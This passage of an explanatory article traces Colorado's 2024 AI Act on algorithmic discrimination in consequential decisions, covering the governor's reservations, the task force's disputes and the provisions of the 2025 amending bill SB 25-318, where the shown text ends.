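# Delays and failed amendments to the Colorado AI Act, 2024 to 2026

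## The 2024 law and the governor's reservations

The Colorado AI Act, Senate Bill 24-205, was a law on the use of artificial intelligence in decisions about jobs, homes, loans, schooling, insurance and medical care. Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat and former internet entrepreneur, signed it on May 17, 2024, making Colorado the first US state with a broad law of this kind. Businesses were to start complying on February 1, 2026. The act never went into effect, and a narrower law replaces it on January 1, 2027, according to a law firm's summary, *Connecticut Enacts AI Framework While Colorado Scales Back Landmark AI Law* (2026).

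The effort to change the act began the day Polis signed it. In an accompanying letter to legislators, he listed his objections and asked them to revise the act before businesses had to comply. Most of the later disputes were about particular clauses.

### What the law required

Nearly everything in the enacted text of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) depends on the term "consequential decision". This is a decision with a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a Colorado resident gets any of the following, or on its cost or terms: education, employment, financial or lending services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance, or legal services.

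An AI system was "high-risk" if it made a consequential decision or was a "substantial factor" in making one. That threshold was low, because the system's output only had to assist in the decision and be capable of altering the outcome. Any score or recommendation about a person counted if someone used it as a basis for the decision, so a company could not avoid the act by having a human make the final decision. The act excluded systems meant for narrow procedural tasks. It also excluded spreadsheets, calculators, spell-checkers and similar tools, unless they became a substantial factor in a consequential decision.

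The act divided responsibility between developers, who build or substantially modify AI systems, and deployers, the businesses or public bodies that use them. If a company buys software that ranks job applicants, the vendor is the developer and the company is the deployer. Both had a duty to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. The act defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact that results from the use of an AI system and disfavors people on grounds such as age, race, sex, disability, religion or limited proficiency in English.

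The act addressed the vagueness of "reasonable care" with a presumption. In a suit by the attorney general, the court would presume that a business had used reasonable care if it had met the act's more specific requirements and any rules the attorney general had written. The attorney general could still try to prove otherwise. In practice, a compliance department would have worked from the specific requirements.

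The law mostly required the vendor to provide documentation. The vendor had to tell the employer the software's purpose, its known harmful uses, its limitations, the kind of data used to train it (in summary), how the vendor had tested it for discrimination, and how a person should monitor it. It also had to post a public statement about its high-risk systems and how it managed their risks. If the vendor learned from its own testing or a customer's credible report that the software had caused discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every customer it knew of. None of these disclosures had to reveal a trade secret.

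The employer's requirements followed the life of the software:

- While using it, the employer had to run a risk management program that was reasonable in light of a recognized standard, such as the framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. It also had to complete an impact assessment, a written review of the system's purpose, data, risks and safeguards. It had to repeat the assessment every year and within 90 days of any substantial modification, and to describe its high-risk systems on its website.
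- Before a decision, it had to tell the applicant that a high-risk system would play a part, and for what purpose.
- After a rejection, it had to give the applicant the main reasons, including how far the system had contributed, what type of data it had processed and where the data came from. The applicant could correct wrong personal data and could appeal, with human review if that was technically feasible.
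- If it discovered that the system had caused discrimination, it had 90 days to notify the attorney general.

Any business that offered an AI system meant to interact with consumers, even one that was not high-risk, also had to tell them that they were dealing with AI, unless a reasonable person would find it obvious.

Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time equivalent employees did not need the risk program, the impact assessment or the website statement, provided they did not train the system on their own data, kept to the uses the developer had disclosed, and gave consumers any comparable impact assessment the developer had supplied. They still owed the duty of care, had to give consumers notices, explanations and appeals, and had to make the required reports to the attorney general. Small developers got no such exemption, which is relevant to the complaints of Colorado's startups.

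Only the attorney general could enforce the act, and a violation counted as a deceptive trade practice under the state's consumer protection law. An applicant who believed the software had discriminated could complain to the attorney general but could not sue under the act, though it did not rule out other legal claims. A business had a defense if it could prove that it had found and fixed a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and that it otherwise complied with a recognized risk framework. This defense protected businesses less than a "right to cure", which gives a business a period to fix a violation before the attorney general can act on it.

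### Four weeks in the legislature, and the Connecticut bill

Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader of the Colorado Senate, introduced *Senate Bill 24-205* on April 10, 2024. Representatives Brianna Titone and Manny Rutinel, also Democrats, sponsored it in the House. The introduced version was in some ways much broader than the final law. It put duties on developers of general-purpose models, required them to mark AI-generated content, and would have taken effect on July 1, 2025. Rodriguez dropped the rules on general-purpose and image-generating AI after industry leaders complained of overregulation, according to The Sum & Substance, a Colorado business news site.

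Other changes made the bill stricter for businesses. In the April version, a system was high-risk only if someone had specifically developed and marketed it, or substantially modified it, for consequential decisions. The final May version classified systems by what they did once in use. It also broadened the definition of a "substantial factor" from a key factor in a human's decision to one that could alter the outcome. Finally, it removed a provision that gave businesses 60 days to cure violations during the first year if the enforcing office thought a cure was possible.

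The Senate passed the bill 23-11 on May 3, according to the official record, the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Five days later, on the last day of the session, the House amended the bill and passed it 41-22, and the Senate accepted the changes and passed it again, 28-7. In the House, two Republicans voted yes and six Democrats voted no. The Sum & Substance described those six as a mix of moderates and civil-rights advocates, so they probably opposed the bill for opposite reasons.

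Colorado was not supposed to be doing this by itself. Rodriguez had worked with James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, on matching bills that other states or Congress could use as a template. The two knew each other from data privacy work and had both helped steer a multistate group of legislators on AI, as Pluribus News reported in *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill*. They kept the texts so close that Colorado businesses looked to Connecticut's amendments for a preview of changes that would reach their own bill a week or two later. Sixteen industry groups complained about this in a letter to Polis, AFSA's *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024). (AFSA, the American Financial Services Association, was one of the sixteen.)

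The Connecticut Senate passed Maroney's bill 24-12 on party lines, according to *Sweeping Artificial Intelligence Bill Stalls in House* (2024), a notice from CBIA, the state's main business association. Connecticut Public (2024) reported in April that the House speaker had warned Maroney he was unlikely to call a vote unless the bill met the concerns of Governor Ned Lamont's administration. Lamont, a Democrat like Maroney, said on Tuesday, May 7, that he would veto the bill, and the House never voted on it. He worried about stifling innovation and objected to any state moving first, saying in an interview quoted in the industry letter that "you shouldn't have one state doing it". The Colorado House gave its own version preliminary approval that night, according to Pluribus News' *Connecticut AI regulation bill crumbles amid Gov's veto threat*.

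Rodriguez therefore had about a day to decide whether to kill his bill or go on alone. Polis's administration had been asking him to turn it into a task force, but he went ahead with the bill. At a hearing in April he had argued against waiting because "every year we wait it gets harder to unravel", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. After the vote he told Pluribus News that AI systems were evolving faster than legislators could write policy on them. He also pointed to the attorney general's rulemaking, which could take comments for more than a year before the start date. Titone cited as a precedent the right-to-repair laws that Colorado had passed ahead of Congress, and she thought federal interest had followed.

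These are decent arguments, but the case for the bill depended on them more in May than in April. At the April hearing, Rodriguez had cited the partnership with Maroney to reassure colleagues that Colorado would not be alone, and by May 8 that reassurance no longer held. Two years later, at the signing of the replacement law, he said of the 2024 act that he was "maybe a little bit ahead of my time" (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

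### Objections from business and from consumer advocates

Polis had until June 7 to sign or veto the bill. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked him for a veto on May 7, before the House had finished with the bill, arguing that legislators had rushed it and that nobody had studied which gaps in existing law it was meant to fill. The Consumer Technology Association and the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, also wanted a veto. Much of Colorado's business lobby instead asked for amendments or a task force.

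The Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies in the state, sent Polis a letter objecting to the bill the day before he signed it. The Colorado Sun (2024) obtained the letter. The association called the process rushed and made three complaints about the text.

It described the definition of AI as so broad that it could cover all software. The act did cover any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, and Patrick Geselbracht of Slalom Consulting, who testified in the House, also thought this would capture technology that is not AI. The breadth would have made little difference for most software, because the heavy duties applied only to high-risk systems, but it could have mattered a great deal to a lender with an old scoring program.

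The association objected to the right of appeal, which an amendment had added to the bill. It argued that people turned down for a loan cannot know whether an algorithm discriminated against them, so they could appeal any decision "simply because it was adverse". This is correct, since the text did not require a person to allege discrimination in order to appeal. Whether that is a defect depends on what one thinks the appeal is for, because someone whose file contains a wrong income figure also has a good reason to want a human to look at it.

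It also found many of the requirements vague and said no one could tell how they would work in practice. The attorney general's rules might have clarified them, but the sixteen groups in the industry letter saw the rulemaking power as another source of uncertainty.

Startups had a narrower worry, that they would be held liable for other people's misuse of their tools. Logan Cerkovnik, founder of Denver's Thumper.ai, planned to offer general-purpose tools such as large language models. He wondered whether he would have to stop banks from uploading loan applications to them, in case a customer misused the tool and then blamed his company. His comments appear in *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations*, a Colorado Newsline article carried by Kiowa County Press. People continued to dispute how to split responsibility between a tool's maker and its user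 for the next two years.

Consumer advocates and unions thought the law too weak. Matt Scherer, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told The Colorado Sun that enforcement was very weak, that the small-business exemption was "way too broad", and that the trade secret exemption left companies room for mischief. In Connecticut Public's *In writing the country's most sweeping AI law, Colorado focused on fairness* (2024), he was also concerned that individuals had no specific right to sue, and said that unions and civil society groups doubted the bill had enough teeth. Alejandra Beatty, president of the Boulder Area Labor Council, thought it too lenient to let companies look for discrimination through internal audits. The attorney general's office, which would have to enforce the law, testified that it feared the bill had too few guardrails.

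Scherer still regarded the result as about as good as he could hope for, given that it originated, he said, in model legislation written by a human resources software company, a reference to Workday. Workday's officials said they had engaged with legislators in Connecticut and other states but not in Colorado. The company congratulated Polis on the law.

The substantive disagreement was over whether existing discrimination law was enough. The Chamber of Progress (2024) argued that a rule for AI alone ignores offline discrimination, and that victims need the same remedies in both cases. The industry letter made a similar point about employment and civil rights law, which protects people whatever technology a company uses. Scherer answered, in effect, that the public knows very little about how companies use these systems to decide who gets a job or an apartment. People cannot easily invoke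 a law against a decision process they have never heard of. This is a strong argument for the notices and explanations, but a weaker one for the impact assessments and risk programs, most of which the public would never have seen.

### The signing statement

Polis signed the bill "with reservations". He first objected that laws against discrimination generally prohibit intentional conduct, and that this bill departed from that practice by "regulating the results of AI system use, regardless of intent". He asked the legislature to reexamine this approach before the law took effect.

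Polis was right that a business could break the law without meaning to discriminate. But the act required businesses only to take reasonable care against known or foreseeable risks, a standard closer to negligence than to strict liability, so they were not liable for every bad result. Its definition of algorithmic discrimination also covered only *unlawful* treatment or impact, so other laws determined which unintended effects were forbidden. Polis therefore somewhat overstated the contrast between the old law and the new. He made a stronger related point, that legislators should consider the effect of a separate anti-discrimination framework just for AI systems.

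Polis's second objection was to the burden of compliance. He complained of a "complex compliance regime" for "all" AI developers and deployers active in the state, with "narrow" exceptions for small deployers. *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*, in The Sum & Substance, reported that he was referring to the developers' reports to deployers and the attorney general, the notices to consumers, and the appeals. "All" is an overstatement, because a business with no high-risk system had little to do beyond telling people when they were talking to a machine. "Narrow" is fair if one counts the duties that small deployers kept. Scherer had called the same exemption far too broad, which is also defensible if one counts the small firms that would have qualified, so any attempt to amend it was going to anger one side further.

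Polis's third objection was to a patchwork of state laws. State-by-state regulation, he wrote, "can have the effect to tamper innovation and deter competition" in an open market. He thought protecting consumers from discrimination by AI was "better considered and applied by the federal government", a passage that the columnist Jon Caldara later quoted against him in Complete Colorado's *Special session a chance to fix artificial intelligence mistake* (2025). Lamont made the same argument. Unlike the other two objections, this one could not be fully met by amending the act, since even a perfect Colorado law would still be one state's law. If Congress did not act, Polis wanted the legislature to amend the act to follow evidence-based recommendations.

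### Why Polis signed, and the calendar he was counting on

Governor Polis signed the Colorado bill, while another Democratic governor with a business background and similar doubts threatened to veto a nearly identical one. People at the Colorado Capitol had speculated that Polis would veto the bill, and he did veto six others on the day he signed it, according to his office's press release, which InsuranceNewsNet ran as *Colo. Gov. Polis Takes Action on Bills* (2024).

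In the statement, the governor wrote that the guardrails, the long timeline for implementation and the limits in the final version were "adequate for me to sign this legislation today", and that he hoped the law would further a national conversation. The timeline seems to have mattered most. The Colorado Sun (2024) later reported that, soon after the session ended on May 8, he told reporters he was encouraged that the provisions would begin only in 2026, which he was confident would leave "ample time" for improvements. In the letter, he asked industry leaders and others to use that time to "fine tune the provisions". Signing let him put Colorado first, preserve the sponsors' work and leave the hard parts for later, but the act would take effect as written unless a majority agreed on something else in time.

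When the governor signed the act, its start date was nearly 21 months away, but the legislature would be in regular session for only part of that time. Colorado's constitution limits the regular session to 120 days, which run from January to early or mid-May. A bill that has not passed by the last day is dead, and its sponsor has to start again the next January. A committee can also kill a bill earlier by voting to "postpone indefinitely", which ends it for that session.

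Outside its regular session, the legislature can act only in a special session. The governor can call one, and legislators may then consider only the subjects listed in the call. Legislators can also convene one themselves with the support of two thirds of each chamber. In June 2024, The Colorado Sun called a special session on the AI law highly unlikely.

The 21 months before businesses had to comply included only one complete regular legislative session, in 2025. The next would open in mid-January 2026, less than three weeks before the compliance date. A task force that the legislature had enlarged in spring 2024 was due to make recommendations in February 2025, a month into that year's session.

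## The search for agreed changes, June 2024 to February 2025

The task force first met at the end of August 2024. By then the governor, the attorney general and the law's sponsor had told businesses in an open letter what they wanted to change.

### The letter of June 13, 2024

About 200 technology executives and venture capitalists had signed a complaint to Polis about the act. The Colorado Sun reported that they included David Cohen, who had founded the startup investor Techstars with Polis and another signer, Brad Feld. Dan Caruso, founding chief executive of the telecom company Zayo, said he had heard of the bill only after it became law, from confused investors and companies. He thought a grocery store that used AI at its checkout might face new reporting requirements. It almost certainly would not have, because ringing up groceries is not a decision about a job, a home or a loan, but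 the belief that it would could still keep investors away.

Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Rodriguez responded on June 13, four weeks after the signing. They promised to revise the act before it took effect and named four specific changes, which appear in Colorado Politics' *Colorado governor, attorney general vow to revise recently-enacted AI law* (2024):

- narrow the definition of AI systems to the "most high-risk systems";
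- regulate developers, rather than smaller companies that use AI inside software they have bought;
- replace "proactive disclosure" with investigations by the attorney general after the fact;
- have consumers appeal to the attorney general, with the Colorado Civil Rights Commission also open to complaints of discrimination.

The three officials added that they did not want each of the 50 states to have its own set of rules, and were open to delaying Colorado's act so that it could match other states' laws.

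They presented the change to appeals as a clarification, but the act clearly required the company itself to hear the appeal. Anyone could already complain to the attorney general, so the change would have removed the company's review of its own decision without giving consumers anything new.

The signers did not define "proactive disclosure", so its reach is harder to judge. They might have meant only the reports of discrimination that businesses had to send the attorney general, or also the vendor's documentation, the website statements, and the notices and explanations for consumers, which together made up most of the act. The promise to smaller companies was just as vague. The act already exempted most deployers with fewer than 50 employees from its heaviest paperwork, so the change would either have done little or have exempted much larger firms.

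On the broad reading, an employer of 200 people that bought software to rank job applicants would have had almost no obligations. A rejected applicant could have written to the attorney general, but might never have learned that software had ranked her. The developer's duty of reasonable care would have survived, although it was the vaguest part of a law that companies had criticized as vague. A business earned the presumption of reasonable care by meeting the act's specific requirements, and few of those would have remained.

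Scherer told The Colorado Sun that the changes would "completely neuter the law", which is about right on the broad reading. He also objected that the officials had proposed them before a task force with labor and consumer members had met. Doug Johnson of the Consumer Technology Association thought the officials had not gone far enough, and told Colorado Politics that his group looked forward to working on a repeal.

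### The task force and its hearings

A separate bill from the same session, the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 24-1468* (2024), turned a task force on facial recognition into the 26-member Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force. The governor and legislative leaders of both parties chose 24 members. The attorney general and the state's chief information officer, or their designees, took the other two seats. Rodriguez chaired the task force, and Titone was vice chair.

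Both sides of the dispute had seats. The Colorado Chamber of Commerce (2024) announced the appointment of its president, Loren Furman. Other members from business included Ruthie Barko of the industry group TechNet, Jon Nordmark of the software company Iterate.ai, and Luke Swanson of the digital coupon company Ibotta. Scherer was a member, along with Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports, Anaya Robinson of the ACLU of Colorado, and Kjersten Forseth, a lobbyist for the Colorado AFL-CIO, the state's union federation. Two law professors from the University of Colorado, Margot Kaminski and Vivek Krishnamurthy, were also members.

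The statute gave the members a much wider job than repairing one law. It listed ten subjects, including facial recognition and "clear quantitative benchmarks" for measuring algorithmic discrimination. Benchmarks would have helped businesses work out what reasonable care meant, but the final report contains none. The statute also set no rule for adopting recommendations. The members sorted proposals by how much consensus each had, so either camp could keep a change off the agreed list by objecting to it.

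The Colorado AI Impact Task Force met six times, according to its *Report and Recommendations* (2025). The first meeting, on August 29, 2024, covered procedure. In September members heard presentations on legal definitions of AI and on the new law. Companies and public-interest groups presented in October, and state agencies in November. On December 20 each camp presented its amendments. Members did not discuss their own recommendations until January 31, 2025, the day before the report was due.

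The October agenda of the Colorado AI Impact Task Force lists 14 panelists, six of whom were task force members. Two of those members, Scherer and Swanson, argued that day about whether the act covered Ibotta's coupons, according to *Business leaders plead for changes in state’s new AI law* in The Sum & Substance (TSS Colorado). Scherer said it clearly did not. Swanson said the wording was loose enough that someone who missed an offer could allege discrimination in a financial matter. Scherer had the better reading, since a discount on groceries is hardly a "financial or lending service", but a company may still want to avoid such a case even if it expects to win.

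Swanson also called the law an "innovation tax" and said Ibotta would probably hire elsewhere if it stood. Rodriguez, who was losing patience, told the October meeting that the presumption of reasonable care was "basically a get-out-of-jail-free card" and asked how the law could still be too burdensome.

### The two sets of amendments

The industry's 17-page December draft, *Proposals to Amend SB 24-205 as Enacted* (2024), came from the Colorado Technology Association, TechNet and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce. Champoux (2024) presented it for the three groups in *Proposals to Improve SB24-205*, beginning with the June letter. Several of the groups' requests put that letter's promises into legal language. Consumers would report concerns to the attorney general instead of appealing to the company. Businesses would hand over documents only when the attorney general had reasonable cause to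 suspect a violation, and would no longer have to report themselves for discrimination.

Other requests went beyond the letter. The groups proposed a 90-day right to cure, which they said would restore an opportunity from earlier versions of the bill. Their version would have been permanent and automatic, whereas the right in the April 2024 version was shorter, discretionary and limited to the first year. They also asked to exempt any creditor subject to the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and their only stated reason was clarity about which businesses the act covered. The exemption would have removed much of the lending business from the act, which lists lending as one of its eight subjects. The groups also proposed that a rejected person be told that AI had been a substantial factor and given the name of the system, instead of the main reasons for the decision.

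Opponents of the appeal objected mostly to the work it would create. Nordmark's company, which had about 100 employees, was handling more than 4,600 applications for four openings. He told The Colorado Sun (2025) that the burden would be massive if some 2,000 of those applicants asked why they had been rejected. His worry was reasonable for a firm that had only recently hired its first HR manager, but the figure holds only if nearly half of the applicants asked and AI had been a substantial factor in every rejection. Lawyers who spoke to the newspaper expected the outside job services that vet candidates to handle the appeals.

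In two other filings, industry groups asked for different changes. BSA, a software trade group, submitted a marked-up copy of the act, which the Colorado General Assembly posted. BSA wanted a system to count as high-risk only if someone had specifically designed or modified it to make consequential decisions, a test close to the one legislators had dropped in May 2024. Chamber of Progress wanted sector-specific rules instead of a general AI law, or at least a delay.

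Thirteen labor, civil rights and consumer groups had written to policymakers earlier in December. In the letter, published by the Consumer Federation of America (2024), they asked the state to keep the broad definition of covered systems, the notices, the impact assessments, the explanations and appeals, and the attorney general's power to write rules. They also wanted the law to let consumers and local district attorneys sue.

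On December 20, Scherer and Gedye made the fuller case in the Public Interest Coalition's slides, *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205)*. They wanted to replace the duty of care with a ban on selling or using discriminatory systems. They argued that discrimination law forbids discriminatory results however careful the employer was, and that the Supreme Court had held 50 years earlier that discrimination does not require intent. This contradicted Polis's signing statement, which described existing law as mostly about intentional conduct. The coalition was right about employment, though some other discrimination laws do require intent. The two camps might have found it easier to agree on how far the act departed from existing law if they had agreed on what that law required.

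The coalition's best evidence came from New York City, which began requiring bias audits of some hiring software in 2023. Few companies complied, because most had decided that the law did not cover their tools, according to a Cornell study that Gedye cited in Colorado Public Radio's *As Colorado refines its law on AI discrimination, privacy and consumer groups* (2024). The law applied only to software that replaced or dominated human judgment, so an employer could avoid it by saying that a score was one factor among many, and nobody outside the company could check. The coalition feared the same would happen in Colorado if legislators narrowed the definition of "substantial factor". New York also enforced its law weakly, according to the slides, so the example cannot show how much of the failure was due to the definition. It does suggest that a narrow definition is risky in a law that relies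 on companies to disclose their own systems.

Scherer and Gedye ended by warning that many of the clauses industry disliked were already compromises. The original bill would have let companies withhold anything they considered "confidential or proprietary". Public-interest groups refused to accept that, and the sponsors settled on an exemption that covered only trade secrets and required companies to notify consumers when they relied on it. If anyone reopened the clause, the coalition would ask to delete the exemption. The industry draft presented at the same meeting would have restored the "confidential or proprietary" wording.

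### What the task force agreed on

The report came out on February 3, according to Privacy Daily's *Colo. AI Task Force Seeks More Time on Thorny Issues* (2025). In it, the members recommended more talks and sorted the proposed changes into four groups.

- Apparent consensus: a "handful of relatively minor proposed changes", none of which they named.
- Consensus achievable with more time: a more specific definition of "consequential decision", the lists of exemptions, the documents that developers give deployers, and the timing of impact assessments. Members agreed that the concerns were valid but not on how to fix them.
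- Consensus dependent on other sections: the definitions of "algorithmic discrimination" and "intentional and substantial modification", the rules on when companies must inform the attorney general, and the deployer's risk management program.
- Firm disagreement: the seven issues in the table below, on which the members said they could make no substantive recommendation.

| Issue in firm disagreement | What industry wanted | What public-interest groups wanted |
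|---|---|---|
| "Substantial factor" | A narrower term; for BSA, only output that actually alters the outcome | The existing breadth or more, up to any use that influences a decision |
| Duty of care | Compliance with the act's requirements settles the matter; developers answer only for known risks | A ban on discriminatory systems, whatever care a company took |
| Small-business exemption | A higher threshold than 50 employees, and cover for small developers | A lower threshold, and no exemption for firms whose systems affect many people |
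| Right to cure | 90 days to fix any violation before a lawsuit | A narrower version of the existing defense, for inadvertent violations affecting fewer than 100 people |
| Trade secrets | Protection for all confidential or proprietary information | No exemption, if legislators reopened the clause |
| Right to appeal | A report to the attorney general | Human review by the company, which could no longer refuse it as against the consumer's interest |
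| Attorney general's rules and the start date | No rules that add requirements; a start on February 1, 2027 | Full power to write rules |

The Colorado Sun later wrote that the report contained four points everyone agreed on, but these appear to be the four on which the members only thought they could agree.

Positions hardened at the end. Consensus still seemed achievable on trade secrets, the attorney general's rules and the start date in a January 30 draft of the Colorado AI Impact Task Force's *Final Recommendations* (2025). The final report lists all three under firm disagreement. Members had met in between, according to Byte Back, a newsletter on privacy law. Business members argued at the meeting that disclosure could expose proprietary information to competitors and foreign adversaries, citing the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Public-interest members answered that the requirements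 were for checking compliance, not to publish secrets. Members also had a heated exchange about small businesses, in which one suggested exempting nobody and scaling the requirements to company size. Titone thought that a company's impact mattered more than its size.

### Why some provisions had to move together

The members gave the definition of algorithmic discrimination as an example. They wrote that agreement on it might depend on what developers and deployers had to do to prevent discrimination and on how the state would enforce those obligations.

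Neither camp could sensibly agree to a definition of algorithmic discrimination before it knew the legal consequences. Suppose that a vendor's software rejects older applicants at an unlawfully high rate. That is algorithmic discrimination under the 2024 act, but the vendor breaks its duty of care only if it failed to take reasonable care, and only the attorney general can sue, so a broad definition adds fairly little to the vendor's legal risk. Under the coalition's proposals, the vendor would be liable however careful it had been, and every rejected applicant could sue, which would give the vendor reason to fight the same definition. The industry draft would have defined algorithmic discrimination as a violation of existing discrimination law and treated the duty of care as met once a company had satisfied the act's other requirements. Consumer groups could perhaps have accepted that definition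 along with a ban on such discrimination, but combined with the industry's version of the duty, it would have left them very little.

The members also linked any change in companies' reports to the attorney general with what happened to the explanations given to consumers. If consumers receive detailed explanations, they can bring complaints themselves, and the attorney general has less need for companies to report their own failures. Cutting both would leave the office with few ways of learning of these failures.

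They were too hopeful in suggesting that the definition of "intentional and substantial modification" might not matter if companies did impact assessments at fixed intervals instead of after each modification. Under the enacted law, anyone who substantially modifies an AI system also becomes a developer, so a startup that adapts another company's model would still have needed to know which changes counted as substantial.

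### What a bill drafter could use

The report described the dispute fairly well but gave Rodriguez almost no wording for amendments, so he had to go back to the competing drafts from December. He could start on the four issues where members accepted that there was a problem, and he knew which clauses he could not amend in isolation. The changes with apparent consensus should have been the easiest to write, but the report does not name them, so he would have had to reconstruct them from the discussions.

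The disputes concerned basic parts of the law: which systems it covered, what it required of companies, who was exempt, and when it took effect. None of the four changes promised in June 2024 had become an agreed amendment. Members firmly disagreed about appeals and the scope of "substantial factor", and they had no consensus even on a delay.

The June letter may have made agreement harder by weakening business's reason to make concessions. The act would take effect as written if the legislature did nothing, but business knew that the governor, the attorney general and the sponsor favored much of what it wanted and would consider a delay. Forseth told The Colorado Sun that industry had offered no concessions. The public-interest groups were hardly compromising either, since they wanted to allow private lawsuits, which the 2024 act ruled out. Titone had told Colorado Public Radio in December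 that the sponsors had needed compromises to pass the act at all.

Businesses could not look to the attorney general for clarity in the meantime either. Privacy Daily reported that Weiser's office planned to write its rules only after legislators had made any changes in 2025. Rodriguez had counted on that rulemaking when he defended the act in 2024.

The task force planned no further hearings, and talks continued in smaller meetings. Rodriguez later told Colorado Politics (2025) that he believed his draft covered 90% of what the governor had sought. That bill, SB 25-318 (Colorado General Assembly, *Concerning consumer protections in interactions with artificial intelligence systems*), redefined algorithmic discrimination as a violation of existing law, much as industry had asked. By the task force's reasoning, this change meant he also had to settle the duty of care.

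## The 2025 amending bill and why its sponsor withdrew it

Rodriguez introduced SB 25-318, which would have deleted the duty of care, late on Monday, April 28, 2025, nine days before the session had to end. Titone was its House sponsor. Rodriguez and the interested groups had met twice a week early in the session and three times a week as he neared a draft, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado Senate introduces bill aimed at fixing 2024 artificial intelligence* (2025). They could not agree on the last pieces, so he settled the wording himself, which he called "an executive decision".

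The 36-page bill would have amended every section of the 2024 act. It would have cut the duties of developers and small deployers but required companies to tell consumers much more about each decision.

### Discrimination law without a duty of care

The 2025 bill would have redefined algorithmic discrimination as the use of an AI system that results in a violation of any local, state or federal anti-discrimination law. It listed six such laws, including the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act. It would also have repealed developers' and deployers' duty of reasonable care, along with the presumption protecting businesses that met the act's specific requirements. The consumer and labor coalition had wanted a ban on discriminatory systems to replace the duty, but the bill did not include one.

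A company whose software discriminated would therefore have broken the older discrimination laws, but the discrimination alone would not have violated the AI act. The attorney general could have sued it under the act for a missing notice or impact assessment. Rodriguez told Colorado Politics that a company already open to a discrimination suit "should be sued under this law anyway", but his bill gave the attorney general no direct way to sue over the discrimination itself. The new definition mostly identified the risks companies should look for in their assessments.

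The bill would have ended the requirement that businesses report discrimination to the attorney general. It would have required them to keep their records for at least three years and hand them over within 90 days if the office asked. Business groups had wanted an end to self-reporting, but the repealed subsection also required vendors to warn customers within 90 days of learning that their software had discriminated. Vendors would still have had to document known harmful uses, but they would have had no deadline for warning existing customers.

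### Who was exempt

Logan Cerkovnik of Thumper.ai had worried in 2024 that he would be liable if a bank misused his general-purpose tools. The bill largely addressed this concern. From January 1, 2027, a developer would have had almost no duties if either it did not promote its system for consequential decisions or its contracts told customers not to use the system that way. On a literal reading, a vendor could have marketed software for screening tenants and escaped most of the act by telling customers in the contract not to use it for that purpose, which Rodriguez probably did not intend. Developers that released their models' weights openly, with enough documentation for others to use them, would also have been exempt.

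The bill offered young startups a smaller concession. A developer that had raised less than $10 million, earned less than $5 million a year and operated for less than five years could have skipped the public statement and most of the detailed documentation for customers. Its customers could have used its systems for no more than 10,000 consequential decisions a year, a cap that would later have fallen to 5,000 and then 2,500. The exemption would have run from April 1, 2027, three months after the duties it lifted took effect, until March 2030.

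In another respect, the bill may have made more companies into developers. Its new definition included anyone who modified a system that made consequential decisions or was a substantial factor in them, and it dropped the requirement that the modification be substantial. Any change a startup made to another company's hiring model would therefore have made the startup a developer. *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan's analysis for the privacy association IAPP, instead read the definition as covering only a system's original creators.

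The bill relieved deployers mainly through employee thresholds, which news reports gave inconsistently. Colorado Politics mentioned 50 employees, the figure in the 2024 act. The bill used much higher numbers, counted employees worldwide, and had a separate schedule for companies that used AI only to recruit external candidates.

| Starting date | Exempt from the risk program, website statement, corrections and appeals | Exempt from all deployer duties when recruiting outside candidates |
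|---|---|---|
| April 1, 2026 | No exemption yet | Employers of any size |
| January 1, 2027 | Fewer than 500 employees | Employers of any size |
| April 1, 2027 | Fewer than 500 | Fewer than 500 |
| April 1, 2028 | Fewer than 250 | Fewer than 500 |
| April 1, 2029 | Fewer than 100 | Fewer than 250 |
| April 1, 2030 | Fewer than 100 | Fewer than 15 |

To qualify for either exemption, the company had to use the system as its developer intended and pass on any comparable impact assessment that the developer had supplied. The general exemption also required that nobody train the system on the company's own data.

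The recruitment schedule was generous at first. Employers of any size that met the conditions would have been exempt from the deployer rules for outside applicants until April 2027, and a firm of 100 people, about the size of Nordmark's, would have been exempt until April 2030. Zweifel-Keegan called this somewhat unusual, since hiring has historically drawn more scrutiny than other uses of AI. The threshold would then have fallen to 15 employees, well below the 50 in the 2024 act, so a business owner who looked only at the final figures could fairly say the bill was stricter.

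The bill would have repealed the 2024 act's exemptions for systems that a federal agency such as the Food and Drug Administration had approved, and for most work under contracts with the Defense Department or NASA. It would instead have exempted systems that a company needed in order to comply with federal law, or that a federal agency had approved specifically for making a consequential decision.

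### Fewer assessments and fuller notices

The bill would have required deployers to complete an impact assessment before first using a system, or by January 1, 2027 if that was later, and then once a year. It would have dropped the requirement to repeat the assessment within 90 days of a substantial modification. But each assessment would have been longer, because it would have had to cover not only discrimination but also accessibility for people who are pregnant, breastfeeding or disabled, and the risk of breaking consumer protection, labor or privacy law. It would also have had to describe the system's validity and reliability.

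A new test would have exempted many deployers from impact assessments. The risk program, the impact assessment, the right to correct data and the right to appeal would have applied only when AI made a decision or was its "principal basis", meaning that no human was meaningfully involved. A person's involvement was meaningful if they seriously considered the available data, including the system's output, and had the authority to change or influence the result. This was a large concession to industry. It also carried some of the risk that the coalition had seen in New York City's law, although the Colorado test at least required the person to consider the data.

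The bill kept the broader "substantial factor" test for consumer notices, so having a human reviewer did not change whether a company had to send them. Before a decision, the company would have had to name the system and its developer and explain what part software and people each played. It would also have had to describe which aspects of the person's life the system evaluated, such as finances, health or behavior, how it evaluated them, and why they were relevant. After an adverse decision, it would have had 30 days to send the main reasons and the categories and sources of data that had counted against the person. A company that could not make these disclosures accurately would have been barred from using the system, which was probably the bill's strictest clause for deployers of complex models they did not understand.

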